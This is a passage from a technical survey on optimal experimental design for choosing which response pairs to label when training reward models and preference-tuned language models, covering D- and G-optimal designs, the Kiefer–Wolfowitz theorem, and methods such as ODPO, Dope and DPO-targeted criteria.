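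The guarantee weakens as the number of items, m, grows. In any design, the product of the shares on a spanning tree's m − 1 edges is at most (1/(m − 1))^(m−1), while equal shares give each edge 2/(m(m − 1)). The D-efficiency of equal shares is therefore at least 2/m, and it approaches 2/m when the items are widely and equally spaced. Equal shares require up to twice as many labels as the optimal design with four items, and up to six times as many with twelve.

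### Why the smallest optimal designs are chains

A saturated design uses the fewest pairs that can identify every reward. For m items this is m − 1 pairs, so the graph of compared pairs is a tree. The determinant of the information matrix is then a single product, which is largest when each pair gets the same share of the comparisons. In *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019), Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe prove that if a saturated design is D-optimal, its graph is a path, a chain in which no item is compared with more than two others.

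The resistance condition gives a short proof. Suppose an item h had three partners in an optimal tree. At least two of them, u and v, would both be better than h or both be worse. Let v be the one further from h. The gap between u and v is no larger than the gap between h and v, so σ′(g_uv) ≥ σ′(g_hv). The only route from u to v runs through h, so R_uv = R_hu + R_hv, which is more than R_hv = (m − 1)/σ′(g_hv). So σ′(g_uv)·R_uv > m − 1, and the design is not optimal. The same argument rules out an item with two partners on the same side, so the chain must run in order of reward.

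A star design, which compares every other item with one reference item, is never D-optimal for four or more items. Star designs are common when people score many systems against one baseline. For equally spaced items, a chain design, which compares only neighbouring items, becomes optimal at a gap of 1.06 between neighbours, regardless of the number of items. With twelve items, the chain uses 11 of the 66 possible pairs.

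Other designs use more than m − 1 pairs but not all of them. Röttger and colleagues conjecture that in the graph of a D-optimal design, every cycle of four or more items has an edge joining two items that are not adjacent in the cycle. Where this holds, the optimal shares are ratios of polynomials in the exponentiated rewards. In their simulations, there were six items, and respondents chose the best of three at a time. When the rewards had a standard deviation of 0.5, equal shares were 99% efficient and the optimal design used essentially all 20 possible sets of three. At a standard deviation of 2, the efficiency of equal shares fell to 54% and the optimal design used about six sets.

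They also analysed 633 cricket matches among 13 teams of the Indian Premier League. At the fitted strengths, the strongest team would beat the weakest about 80% of the time. A schedule in which every pair meets equally often would be 98.8% efficient, whereas the actual schedule was 77.5% efficient. When items are this close in quality, an optimal design gains almost nothing over comparing every pair equally often.

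League organisers know something about the teams beforehand. In *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, Glickman and Jensen say that a weakness of the usual paired-comparison designs is that they make such knowledge difficult to use, and that the pairing methods that do use it are often ad hoc.

### How the shape of the graph governs error

Besides the determinant, a design can be judged by the total squared error of the estimated rewards. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that for maximum likelihood this error is at most a constant times m/(μ₂n), where μ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of V, the Laplacian without the label weights (the smallest is always zero). Their lower bound, which holds for any estimator, also rises as eigenvalues shrink. A small μ₂ means that few labels link one group of items to the rest of the graph.

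Here are three designs for twelve items. The last column gives the exact large-sample error when all items are equally good.

| Design | μ₂ | Upper bound, relative to all pairs | Exact squared error, relative to all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0.182 | 1 | 1 |
| Star | 0.091 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Chain | 0.006 | 29 | 4.3 |

The chain does badly because the estimated gap between its two ends is the sum of 11 noisy estimates. Its squared error is more than twice the star's, but both designs have the same D-efficiency here, 63%, because each has one spanning tree, with the same product of weights.

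The chain looks much better for widely spaced items, but the bound doesn't reflect this. The label weights affect the bound only through constants that depend on the largest reward allowed, so it doesn't account for the benefit of avoiding predictable comparisons. The bound is a good guide when the gaps are small or unknown, but a poor one when the order is known and the gaps are large.

Shah and colleagues also compare pairwise labels with numerical scores. The error scales with m and n in the same way for both, up to constant factors, even though a score seems to carry far more than one bit. The choice between them therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is.

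Sparse designs also depend heavily on the model. A chain estimates the gap between best and worst by adding up intermediate gaps, which is valid only if rewards are additive and the link function is known. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) drops both assumptions and requires only that win probabilities be consistent with an ordering of the items. Its main result is that a connected graph no longer guarantees consistent estimation, as it does in parametric models. If the graph contains a large set of items that are never compared with each other, the error can remain above zero even with unlimited labels. Alternate items in a chain form such a set, as do all the items of a star except its centre.

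### The dispute over utility balance

Market researchers ran into the same trade-off when designing questionnaires about products. They call an option's reward its utility, and a question is utility-balanced if its options are about equally attractive. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, criticised the habit of assuming that all coefficients are zero. With reasonable prior estimates, an experimenter can swap or relabel attribute levels to make the options in each question closer in utility. This makes other desirable properties worse, such as how independently attributes vary and how few levels the options share. Over five designs, Huber and Zwerina found that the process cut the number of respondents needed for a given error by 10–50%. The savings were smaller but still substantial when the priors were badly wrong.

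However, balancing the options' rewards does not necessarily maximize efficiency. Suppose one attribute, such as price, can take any value, and the experimenter uses it to keep the reward gap at c in every question while the other attributes vary independently. With d parameters, the determinant is proportional to c²σ′(c)^d, which is largest when c·tanh(c/2) = 2/d. The better option should then win 92% of the time for one parameter, 82% for two, 77% for three, 67% for eight and 52% for 768. The optimum moves towards exact balance as parameters are added but never reaches it, because the determinant is zero at c = 0. Both sides are therefore partly right, since how balanced the questions should be depends largely on the number of parameters.

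Questionnaires that pursue balance adaptively, choosing each question from the answers so far, can make minor attributes look more important relative to major ones than they are. In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2004) prove that, for a product with two binary attributes and respondents who state how strongly they prefer one option, adaptive balancing biases the estimated attribute weights upwards, and the smaller weights proportionally more. The bias arises because errors in early answers influence which questions come next. This criticism does not apply to Huber and Zwerina's designs, which are fixed before the first answer.

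Critics also worry that people find near-equal options tiring to compare and answer carelessly. The plain Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for this, but Liu and colleagues' label weight, β²σ′(βg), does if the reliability β can vary from pair to pair. For feature differences of the same size, and with β = 1, a tie has a weight of 0.25 and an 82-to-18 question about 0.145. A fairly modest drop in reliability on the tie, about 24%, is enough to remove its advantage, since 0.76² × 0.25 is about 0.145.

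### From attribute profiles to response pairs

Unlike a questionnaire designer, a developer can't set the features of the items being compared. Language models produce the responses, and the developer chooses among the resulting pairs. No one can create a response's exact opposite by reversing all 768 coordinates of its hidden representation, so the rules about how many attributes should differ have no direct counterpart for response pairs. A developer also can't hold the reward gap at a chosen size while everything else varies independently. A developer could prompt a model for variants that differ in length or tone, but other features would probably change too.

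The graph results assume that each item has its own separate reward. With 10,000 prompts and 12 responses each, that would mean estimating 110,000 unknown gaps. The graph would also split into 10,000 unconnected pieces, because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt. Shared features solve this because a label on one prompt also informs the reward on another. Labels on entirely different prompts can then determine the gap between two responses, so no chain of comparisons has to link them. The graph results are better suited to problems where a few items each get many comparisons, such as ranking language models.

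Results that depend only on the information matrix M carry over to linear reward learning. A saturated design for d features uses d linearly independent feature differences and should give each the same share of the queries. The optimality condition becomes σ′(z·θ) zᵀM⁻¹z ≤ d for every candidate feature difference z, where θ is the vector of reward weights. Sparse designs are still risky when θ is uncertain, and spreading queries evenly over the pool is still hard to improve on when the reward gaps are small and the pool is well balanced.

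The factorial work also showed that the best pairs for estimating separate attribute effects carry no information about two-way interactions. If annotators value detail only when an answer is correct, a developer fitting a linear reward model can't learn this from any number of labels on those pairs.

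## G-optimal designs and the equivalence theorem

A confidence ellipsoid with a small volume can still be long in one direction, and a pair whose feature difference points that way will have a badly estimated reward gap. G-optimality targets the worst such pair. A G-optimal design minimises

g(λ) = max zᵀV(λ)⁻¹z,

where the maximum runs over every pair z in the pool, including pairs that the design never sends to annotators.

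This one number limits the error on every pair at once. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|z·(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ √( (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀV(θ̂ − θ*) ) · √( zᵀV⁻¹z ).

The first factor does not depend on z, and by the fixed-design bound of Zhu and colleagues, it is at most r with probability at least 1 − δ. When that bound holds, every estimated reward gap in the pool is within r·√g(λ) of the true gap. Since r is the same whichever pairs the developer labels, the design affects this guarantee only through g(λ).

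### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

Minimising the largest of many terms that involve V⁻¹ looks harder than maximising a determinant. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two problems have the same solution. If the feature differences in the pool span all d dimensions, three statements about a design λ are equivalent:

- λ maximises det V(λ), so it is D-optimal.
- λ minimises g(λ), so it is G-optimal.
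- g(λ) = d.

There is always an optimal design that uses at most d(d+1)/2 pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) states the equivalence for any compact set of feature vectors, so the pool can be infinite.

The proof that g(λ) can't be smaller than d takes two lines. For any design with an invertible V,

Σ λ_z zᵀV⁻¹z = tr( V⁻¹ Σ λ_z z zᵀ ) = tr(I) = d.

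The left-hand side is a weighted average of the prediction variances, and the largest value is at least the average.

The rest of the proof uses the concavity of log det V(λ) in the shares. Moving a small share of the labels to pair z changes log det V(λ) at the rate zᵀV⁻¹z − d. At a D-optimal design no such move can increase it, so zᵀV⁻¹z ≤ d for every pair, and g(λ) = d. Conversely, if g(λ) = d, no small move increases the determinant, so by concavity λ is a global maximum.

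The limit on the number of pairs comes from the dimension of the space of symmetric d × d matrices, which is d(d+1)/2. If a design uses more pairs than that, their matrices z zᵀ are linearly dependent, so the developer can shift labels among the pairs without changing V until one pair's share reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most d(d+1)/2 pairs. That is 55 pairs for d = 10 but 295,296 for d = 768, about 30 times a labelling budget of 10,000. In large feature spaces, this part of the theorem is therefore little help to someone who must give each pair a whole number of labels.

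In an optimal design, the average variance over the labels is d and no pair's variance exceeds d, so every pair that receives labels has a variance of exactly d. Annotators therefore see pairs that are among the worst-predicted in the pool. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* explains this geometrically. The set of all x with xᵀV⁻¹x ≤ d is the smallest-volume ellipsoid that contains every feature difference, and labels go only to pairs whose feature differences lie on its surface.

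The theorem can also be used to check a design λ without knowing the optimal one. Let V and V* be the covariance matrices of λ and the optimal design. The geometric mean of the eigenvalues of V⁻¹V* is at most their arithmetic mean, which is at most g(λ)/d, so the D-efficiency of λ is at least d/g(λ). For example, a design with g(λ) = 1.1d needs at most 10% more labels than the optimal design.

The minimum is d for every pool, so d also limits what any design can achieve. Since σ′ never exceeds 0.25, the large-sample standard error of the worst pair's reward gap is at least 2√(d/n). With d = 768 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.55, more than half the reward gap of 1 at which one response wins 73% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes at least 400d labels, which is 4,000 for d = 10 and about 307,000 for d = 768.

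### A pool with one unusual pair

Suppose the pool has 100 pairs, and each item is described by two features. In 99 pairs the feature difference is e₁ = (1, 0), and in the remaining pair it is e₂ = (0, 1). Uniform sampling gives V = diag(0.99, 0.01). The variance is 1/0.99 ≈ 1.01 for each of the 99 pairs and 1/0.01 = 100 for the remaining pair, so g = 100. The optimal design assigns half the labels to each direction. Then V = diag(0.5, 0.5), and every pair has a variance of 2, which equals d.

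The same design is optimal under both criteria, as the equivalence theorem guarantees, but how far uniform sampling falls short depends on the criterion. Uniform sampling needs 50 times as many labels to match the optimal design's worst-case variance, but only about five times as many to match its determinant. The determinant gap is smaller because good precision on e₁ partly makes up for poor precision on e₂.

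The price is that the variance for the 99 common pairs doubles. Averaged over the pool, though, the variance is 2 under both designs. This follows from the trace identity: under uniform sampling, the average over the labels is also the average over the pool, so it equals d. Since a G-optimal design keeps every pair at or below d, its average over the pool is never worse than that of uniform sampling. (A design that minimised the average would give the unusual pair about 9% of the labels and reach 1.2. The next section covers such targets.)

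With 1,000 labels, the optimal design assigns 500 to a single pair. This is sensible if 500 different people label the pair and it represents something that matters. If the pair is unusual because one response is corrupted text, half the labels measure how much annotators dislike corrupted text. G-optimal designs assign the most labels to extreme pairs, so a developer should clean the pool before computing the design.

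### What the weighted version guarantees

Replacing every z by √σ′(z·θ)·z turns V into the information matrix M, and the theorem then gives the optimality condition from the previous section. A design maximises det M(λ, θ) exactly when

max σ′(z·θ) · zᵀM⁻¹z = d.

The theorem now bounds the variance multiplied by the label weight, so for the variance itself it guarantees only zᵀM⁻¹z ≤ d/σ′(z·θ). This bound is 4d for a tie but about 101d for a pair that one response wins 99% of the time. *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (2022) also notes that for logistic labels the smallest achievable maximum variance may be large, and that the only general bound is a crude one, d divided by the smallest label weight.

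The two goals can lead to very different designs. For example, suppose two pairs have differences e₁ and e₂, where the first pair is a tie and one response wins the second 99% of the time. The label weights are 0.25 and 0.0099. An even split of the labels maximises the determinant of M, whatever the weights. With 10,000 labels, this split gives the reward gaps standard errors of 0.03 for the tie and 0.14 for the lopsided pair. Minimising the larger of the two variances would put 96% of the labels on the lopsided pair, which makes both standard errors 0.10.

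The even split is usually the better choice. If the developer only wants to know which response is better, an error of 0.14 hardly matters for a gap of 4.6, while precision on a tie is much more useful. *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* also considers a third criterion, which minimises the largest value of σ′(z·θ)²·zᵀM⁻¹z, or n times the large-sample variance of a pair's predicted win probability. Since σ′ ≤ 0.25, a D-optimal design for M keeps this value at or below d/4 for every pair, a limit that the paper describes as overly pessimistic.

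### ODPO: from variance to the choice of responses

Scheid and colleagues turn the unweighted theorem into a complete offline procedure, ODPO, and judge it by simple regret. After training, the reward model picks one response for each prompt in the pool. Simple regret is the largest gap in true reward, over all prompts, between the best available response and the one picked. Only these final choices count, because showing annotators two bad responses does no harm. They prefer this target to the probability of finding the best response, since two responses can be so close in reward that telling them apart is meaningless.

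The procedure has five steps.

1. Compute the feature differences between all responses to the same prompt.
2. Find a design λ with g(λ) ≤ (1 + ε)d, using the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an iterative method that a later section explains.
3. Request nλ_z labels for each pair z, rounded up to a whole number.
4. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood with a penalty of strength κ, then project it onto the set of vectors of length at most 1.
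5. For each prompt, choose the response with the highest estimated reward.

The analysis starts with a single prompt. Let a be the feature vector of the truly best response and â that of the chosen one. Since θ̂ scores the chosen response at least as highly, θ̂·(a − â) ≤ 0. Subtracting this from the loss can only increase it, so

θ*·(a − â) ≤ (θ* − θ̂)·(a − â) ≤ ‖θ* − θ̂‖_W · ‖a − â‖_W⁻¹,

where W is the sum of z zᵀ over all the labels plus κI, and ‖x‖_A stands for √(xᵀAx). Scheid and colleagues obtain the second inequality from Hölder's inequality, which here is the Cauchy–Schwarz step used above.

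The first factor is the estimation error, and the second depends only on the design. Because a − â is the difference between two responses to the same prompt, it is in the pool, and the design limits its norm to √((1 + ε)d/n). This bound holds whichever response the model chooses, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which comparisons will matter.

Multiplying the two limits gives the main theorem. If all feature vectors and θ* have length at most 1 and n ≥ d², then with probability at least 1 − δ the simple regret is at most

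20(1 + ε) · √(d/n) · [ √( 2 log(1/δ) + d log(κ^(1−1/d) + 4n/(d κ^(1/d))) ) + √κ ].

With κ = 1/d, this is of order d/√n up to logarithmic factors. Scheid and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, discussed in a later section.

The logarithm of n can be avoided because ODPO chooses all its pairs in advance, so the fixed-design bound applies. Multiplying that bound by √d gives a rate of d/√n.

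The theorem's constants are too large for its bound to be informative at realistic budgets. Its assumptions already limit simple regret to at most 2, and with ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the bound first drops below 2 at about 300,000 labels for d = 10 and about 2.2 billion for d = 768. The factor of 20 depends on the assumption that reward gaps are at most 2, which keeps σ′ at or above 0.1. If gaps could reach 6, the same argument would give a factor of about 800. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how ODPO performs at budgets too small for the bound to be informative.

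Part of the looseness comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which covers errors in every direction even though the pool contains only N differences. For numerical feedback, *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* notes that a union bound over a finite set reduces the squared error from order d²/n to order d/n times the logarithm of the set's size. With 660,000 pairs, that logarithm is 13.4. Substituting it for one factor of d = 768 would shrink the limit on each gap by a factor of about √(768/13.4) ≈ 7.6, ignoring constants.

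### When prompts arrive one at a time

ODPO needs the whole pool at the start. Scheid and colleagues also consider a developer who receives prompts one by one and must pick a pair from the current prompt's responses before seeing the next. They prove that if an adversary chooses the prompts, no method can guarantee that its regret converges to zero.

The example has two features. The available responses are e₁ and −e₁ for the first n − 1 prompts, and e₂ and −e₂ for the last. The true θ* is either e₂ or −e₂, so all responses to the earlier prompts have zero reward, and their labels are coin flips that carry no information about θ*. The developer's only evidence is the single label on the last prompt, where the reward gap is 2. That label is wrong 12% of the time, and choosing the wrong response gives a regret of 2. Even the best method therefore has an expected regret of about 0.24, however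 large n is.

An offline design avoids the problem because the last prompt is known in advance and gets half the labels. The impossibility argument also fails without an adversary: if prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, any direction that matters often will also appear often. The remaining risk is that users later send prompts whose responses differ in ways that no pair in the pool covered.

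### Dope: questions with several answers

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* extends the equivalence theorem to its setting of L questions with K answers each. Its method, Dope, chooses which questions to ask under two kinds of feedback:

- **Absolute feedback:** the annotator gives every answer a numerical score, equal to its true reward plus noise.
- **Ranking feedback:** the annotator ranks all K answers according to the Plackett–Luce model. The annotator picks the best answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the next best from those left in the same way, and so on. With two answers this is the Bradley–Terry model.

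For each question i, let Aᵢ be the matrix whose columns are the K feature vectors under absolute feedback, or all K(K − 1)/2 feature differences under ranking feedback. The covariance matrix becomes V(λ) = Σ λᵢ AᵢAᵢᵀ, and the variance of a question becomes tr(AᵢᵀV⁻¹Aᵢ), the sum of the variances of its columns. The theorem still holds. Maximising det V minimises the largest variance over all questions, the minimum is d, and d(d+1)/2 questions are enough. The proof is the one above with z zᵀ replaced by AᵢAᵢᵀ. A design over questions is more restrictive than one over pairs, because the developer must collect every comparison in a list, not just the informative ones.

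When questions are sampled from this design with absolute feedback, the squared prediction error summed over a question's columns is of order d²/n. The paper shows that uniform sampling can't guarantee this. In a larger version of the 100-pair example, the answer to only one of L questions reveals a certain feature, so by the same argument the error under uniform sampling grows in proportion to L.

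For ranking feedback, the error bound has an extra factor of K⁶, which is 15,625 for five answers. This would mean that longer rankings make learning harder, although each one contains more information. The factor comes largely from a borrowed concentration bound that, according to the paper, may not be tight. In the simulations with the most questions, the number of misordered pairs per question was 0.57 with two answers and 0.45 with five, even though five answers can produce ten misordered pairs and two can produce only one. (The error bars are wider than this difference.)

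The second guarantee covers the ranking loss, which counts the pairs of answers that the fitted model puts in the wrong order. For absolute feedback with noise of unit scale, its expected value is at most

2 Σ exp( −Δ²n/(8d) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers to the same question and Δ is the pair's reward gap. (The conference version of *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* has 4d where a later version has 8d, which is what the proof supports.) With d = 36, this guarantees less than a 1% chance of misordering a pair with a gap of 0.5 after about 6,100 questions. For a gap of 0.1 it takes about 150,000. The bound for ranking feedback has the same form, but with a factor of K⁴ in the denominator and an extra d in the exponent, so it is uninformative until n is at least of order d².

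According to the paper, its designs may not be optimal for ranking. G-optimality treats an error of 0.3 the same way on every pair, but such an error reverses the order only when the true gap is smaller than 0.3. A design for ranking would need more precision on close pairs, and finding those pairs requires an estimate of θ*.

The experiments compare Dope with four baselines: uniform sampling, a design based on each question's average answer, sampling from the centres of clusters of questions, and APO, an earlier method that greedily reduces the largest error over pairs. With absolute feedback on 400 synthetic questions, Dope's ranking loss fell fastest, but most baselines were close. The differences were larger with ranking feedback. The table gives the number of questions the closest baselines took to reach their lowest loss, and the number Dope took to match it.

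| Dataset | Questions and answers | Features d | Closest baselines | Dope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400 questions, 4 answers | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 2,000 questions, 5 answers | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 questions, 2 answers | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

Uniform sampling was among the closest baselines on the synthetic and Anthropic data, while APO alone was closest on Nectar. Each figure is an average over 100 runs.

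The threefold savings come from favourable conditions. The questions and answers in Nectar and the Anthropic dataset are real, but the feedback is simulated from a Plackett–Luce model fitted to the real preferences. The reward is therefore exactly linear in the features, and simulated annotators give independent answers when they see the same question repeatedly. There are also few features, because the experimenters projected 768-dimensional embeddings of questions and answers down to 10 or 6 dimensions and multiplied them together. The results show that the design estimates a correctly specified model efficiently, but they do not show that it produces a better reward model from human labels.

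Another test compares V with M for pairs of answers, using 500 labels and 36 features. Dope uses V throughout, while the plug-in designs use V only for a pilot batch and then switch to M evaluated at the estimated θ.

| Design | Largest squared error in a reward gap | Share of pairs misordered |
|---|---|---|
| V throughout (Dope) | 15.8 | 10.7% |
| M after a pilot of 100 | 100.4 | 14.2% |
| M after a pilot of 200 | 65.8 | 11.4% |
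| M after a pilot of 300 | 30.5 | 10.3% |
| M after a pilot of 400 | 19.8 | 10.4% |
| M at the true θ* | 9.2 | 9.2% |

Knowing θ* would cut the largest squared error by about 40%, but estimating it from 100 labels makes that error six times as large as Dope's, probably because a poor estimate gives low weights to informative pairs and the design then avoids them. The paper finds no strong evidence for plug-in designs and recommends the simpler V. That is reasonable at this budget, although the designs with pilots of 300 and 400 misordered slightly fewer pairs than Dope. Even the design that used the true θ* left a worst-case error of about 3 in a reward gap, which is the difference between a tie and a 95-to-5 preference.

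## Designs aimed at chosen targets or at the final policy

D-optimal and G-optimal designs are chosen for accuracy over the whole pool, so they can use many labels on pairs whose reward gaps nobody will need, such as the unusual pair in the previous section's 100-pair pool. The pairs that annotators can label also often differ from the pairs that the reward model will later be used on.

### The transductive criterion

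Let the targets be the feature differences t whose reward gaps the developer wants to know. A transductive design spreads the labels over the pool so as to minimise

max tᵀV(λ)⁻¹t,

where the maximum runs over the targets only. If the targets are the whole pool, this is G-optimality.

*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (Fiez, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bartender who lets a customer taste affordable whiskies to learn which expensive one to recommend. For a reward model, the targets might be responses to private prompts that annotators are not allowed to read.

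The best pair to label need not be a target. Suppose the only target is a pair of responses with feature difference t = (0, 0.5), and the pool also contains a pair with feature difference z = (0, 2). The reward gap of t is a quarter of the reward gap of z. If labels on the two pairs are equally noisy, estimating the gap of t from n labels on z therefore gives 1/16 of the variance that n labels on t would give. With Bradley–Terry labels, the advantage depends on the size of the gaps, because the label on z is also more predictable.

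| Target's reward gap | Longer pair's reward gap | Labels on the target that match one label on the longer pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 0.26 |

How precisely a design can estimate the target gaps depends on how far the targets extend relative to the pool. Take the convex hull of all feature differences in the pool and their negatives, and let c be the largest factor by which all the targets can be scaled and still lie in the hull. Fiez and colleagues show that the smallest achievable worst-case variance is at most d/c², because a G-optimal design keeps the variance at every point of the hull at or below d, and each target is 1/c times such a point. Targets twice as far out as the hull can therefore have a variance of up to 4d. If a target has a component in a direction in which no pair in the pool differs, no design can estimate its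 gap.

### Where the criterion comes from

The criterion comes from linear bandits, in which a learner takes noisy measurements of items to find the one with the highest reward, and the reward is again linear in known features. As Fiez and colleagues recount, Soare, Lazaric and Munos connected this search to G-optimal design in 2014. G-optimal design minimises the variance of each item's estimated reward, but the learner needs only the differences between the items' rewards to find the best one. Soare and colleagues therefore also proposed the XY-allocation, a design for estimating those differences.

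Their benchmark has become standard. The items are the coordinate vectors e₁, …, e_d and x′ = (cos 0.01, sin 0.01, 0, …), and the true parameter is 2e₁. The best item is e₁, and its reward exceeds that of x′ by only 0.0001. If n measurements are split evenly between these two, the estimated difference in their rewards has variance 4/n. But the vector e₁ − x′ lies almost exactly along e₂, so the most useful item to measure is e₂, even though its reward is zero. Putting nearly all measurements on e₂ reduces the variance to about 0.0001/n.

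The learner doesn't know in advance which two items will be the leaders, so Fiez and colleagues use an algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, it computes a transductive design for the differences between the remaining items and measures until it has estimated every difference accurately enough. It then discards the items that are clearly behind, halves the permitted error and repeats. The number of measurements is within logarithmic factors of a lower bound for any method, whereas a design fixed in advance can need on the order of d times as many. Adapting the design can therefore help even with numerical feedback, where V doesn't depend on θ, because the differences worth estimating do depend on θ.

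ODPO's pool already consists of differences between responses to the same prompt, so its G-optimal design is an XY-allocation within each prompt's responses. What it lacks is the narrowing, since it sees no labels until the end. (The lower bound of Fiez and colleagues also divides each variance by the squared gap. Zhao and Jun use a similar ratio for getting every preference's sign right, a goal that the section on near-ties covers.)

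### Worst-case and average targets

For a worst-case target the developer needs only a list. With an estimate of how often each target will matter, the developer can minimise an average instead. If target t has frequency q_t, the average variance is

Σ q_t tᵀV⁻¹t = tr(T V⁻¹), where T = Σ q_t t tᵀ.

T is the covariance matrix of the targets. Using M in place of V accounts for the label weights.

If every pair in the 100-pair pool is equally likely to matter, the average is 0.99/(1 − s) + 0.01/s, where s is the unusual pair's share of the labels. The average is smallest when each direction's share is proportional to the square root of its frequency, which gives the unusual pair the 9% share mentioned in the previous section.

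| Design | Share for the unusual pair | Variance, common pairs | Variance, unusual pair | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 1% | 1.01 | 100 | 2 |
| Worst-case target | 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average target | 9% | 1.1 | 11 | 1.2 |

Which of the last two rows is better depends on how harmful a mistake on the unusual pair would be. If that pair is the one question in a hundred about drug doses, the developer should either keep the worst-case target or give the pair a larger q.

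### From the final policy to a target

Choosing T by hand is awkward because the developer usually wants a good language model and has no particular list of comparisons in mind. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, instead derive the target from the training objective.

A policy π gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). Training starts from a reference policy π₀ and aims to maximise

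J(π) = expected reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β > 0 sets the price of moving. The optimal policy π* makes each response's probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r*(x, y)/β), where r* is the true reward.

Han and colleagues assume the policy is trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits it to the labels without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry likelihood with β log(π_θ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the reward. For a log-linear policy, with π_θ(y|x) proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)), this is the linear Bradley–Terry model with reward weights β(θ − θ₀). In the rest of this section, θ is the policy's parameter, θ₀ is the reference policy's parameter, and θ* is the optimal policy's parameter.

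The reduction to parameter error takes two steps. Solving the formula for π* for the reward and substituting it into J gives an exact identity for the shortfall:

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π‖π*), averaged over prompts.

Close to its minimum, the KL divergence is quadratic in the parameter error Δ = θ̂ − θ*, so the shortfall is about

(β/2) · ΔᵀI(θ*)Δ.

Here I(θ*) is the Fisher information of the policy, not the identity matrix. For a log-linear policy, it is the covariance of the features φ over responses drawn from π*, averaged over prompts. An error in θ therefore doesn't matter if it lies along a direction in which the features of the optimal policy's responses to any given prompt are constant.

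(The paper claims that the second derivative of the shortfall is βI(θ) at every θ. This is true in general only at θ*. For log-linear policies the paper's quadratic bounds still hold, because the KL divergence is half a weighted average of ΔᵀIΔ along the line between θ̂ and θ*.)

The other ingredient is the size of Δ. Let g be the derivative of a pair's modelled reward gap with respect to θ, and let Σ_D be the average of g gᵀ over the pairs that a design D selects. For a log-linear policy g = βz, so Σ_D is simply β²V. Up to constants, the estimate's error covariance is Σ_D†/n, where † denotes an inverse restricted to the directions that comparisons can reveal. Combining the two gives the criterion:

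minimise tr( I(θ*) Σ_D† ).

This is an average transductive criterion. The covariance of a random vector is half the expected outer product of the difference between two independent draws, so I(θ*) is half of T when the targets are pairs of responses drawn from the optimal policy. The best labels are those that predict the reward gaps between responses the finished model would give.

### How closely the bounds match

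Han and colleagues prove an upper bound for DPO and a lower bound for any estimator. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ, the DPO policy's shortfall is at most

(C₁/n) · tr( I(θ*) Σ_D† ).

The proof compares noise with curvature, as in the fixed-design bound. For the lower bound, θ* is drawn from a smooth prior, and the van Trees inequality (a Bayesian relative of the Cramér–Rao bound) limits how accurately θ* can be estimated from n labels. Averaged over the prior, any estimator's shortfall is at least C₂/n times the average trace.

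The bounds depend on n and the trace in the same way, with a rate of 1/n, but their constants are far apart. For general policies, C₁ grows in proportion to the number of identifiable directions divided by δ, which is 15,360 for 768 directions and δ = 0.05. The result for log-linear policies avoids this factor. Both results also depend on how much I(θ) can vary over the permitted parameters. With eight responses per prompt, logits between −1 and 1, and feature vectors of length at most 1, C₁ is at least 12 million times C₂, even if the responses are as well separated as those limits allow. Bounds this far apart can't establish that a design with a third of another's trace will produce a better policy.

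Large-sample theory gives a better reason to use a trace. For a log-linear policy and large n, the expected shortfall is approximately

(β/2n) · tr( I(θ*) F_D⁻¹ ),

where F_D = β²M is the information matrix for the policy's parameter. The only difference from the paper's criterion is the label weight σ′.

### The missing label weights

The paper writes down F_D in its lower-bound proof but replaces every weight with the maximum, 0.25. The upper bound replaces every weight with the smallest value it can take. The constants account for both replacements, so the theorems still hold, but the design can change.

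Suppose prompts A and B each have only two responses, which form the tie and the 99-to-1 pair from the previous section, with feature differences e₁ and e₂. Suppose also that the reference policy gives the two responses to each prompt equal probability. If β = 1, the optimal policy gives the preferred response on prompt B 99% of the time. The entries of I(θ*) and the label weights are both proportional to 0.25 for A and 0.0099 for B. The two factors cancel in the large-sample formula, which becomes proportional to 1/λ_A + 1/λ_B, so an even split is best. The paper's criterion is proportional to 0.25/λ_A + 0.0099/λ_B and gives prompt B only 17% of the labels. That design needs 1.8 times as many labels as the even split to reach the same shortfall.

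### Replacing θ* by the reference policy

Since θ* is unknown before labelling, Han and colleagues evaluate the criterion at θ₀. They justify this by arguing that the KL penalty keeps the final policy near the reference. For a log-linear policy, Σ_D doesn't depend on θ, so replacing θ* with θ₀ changes only the target, from pairs that the optimal policy would produce to pairs that the reference policy produces. If the pool consists of independent samples from the reference policy, the criterion at θ₀ is roughly proportional to the average prediction variance over the pool, shown in the last column of the table above.

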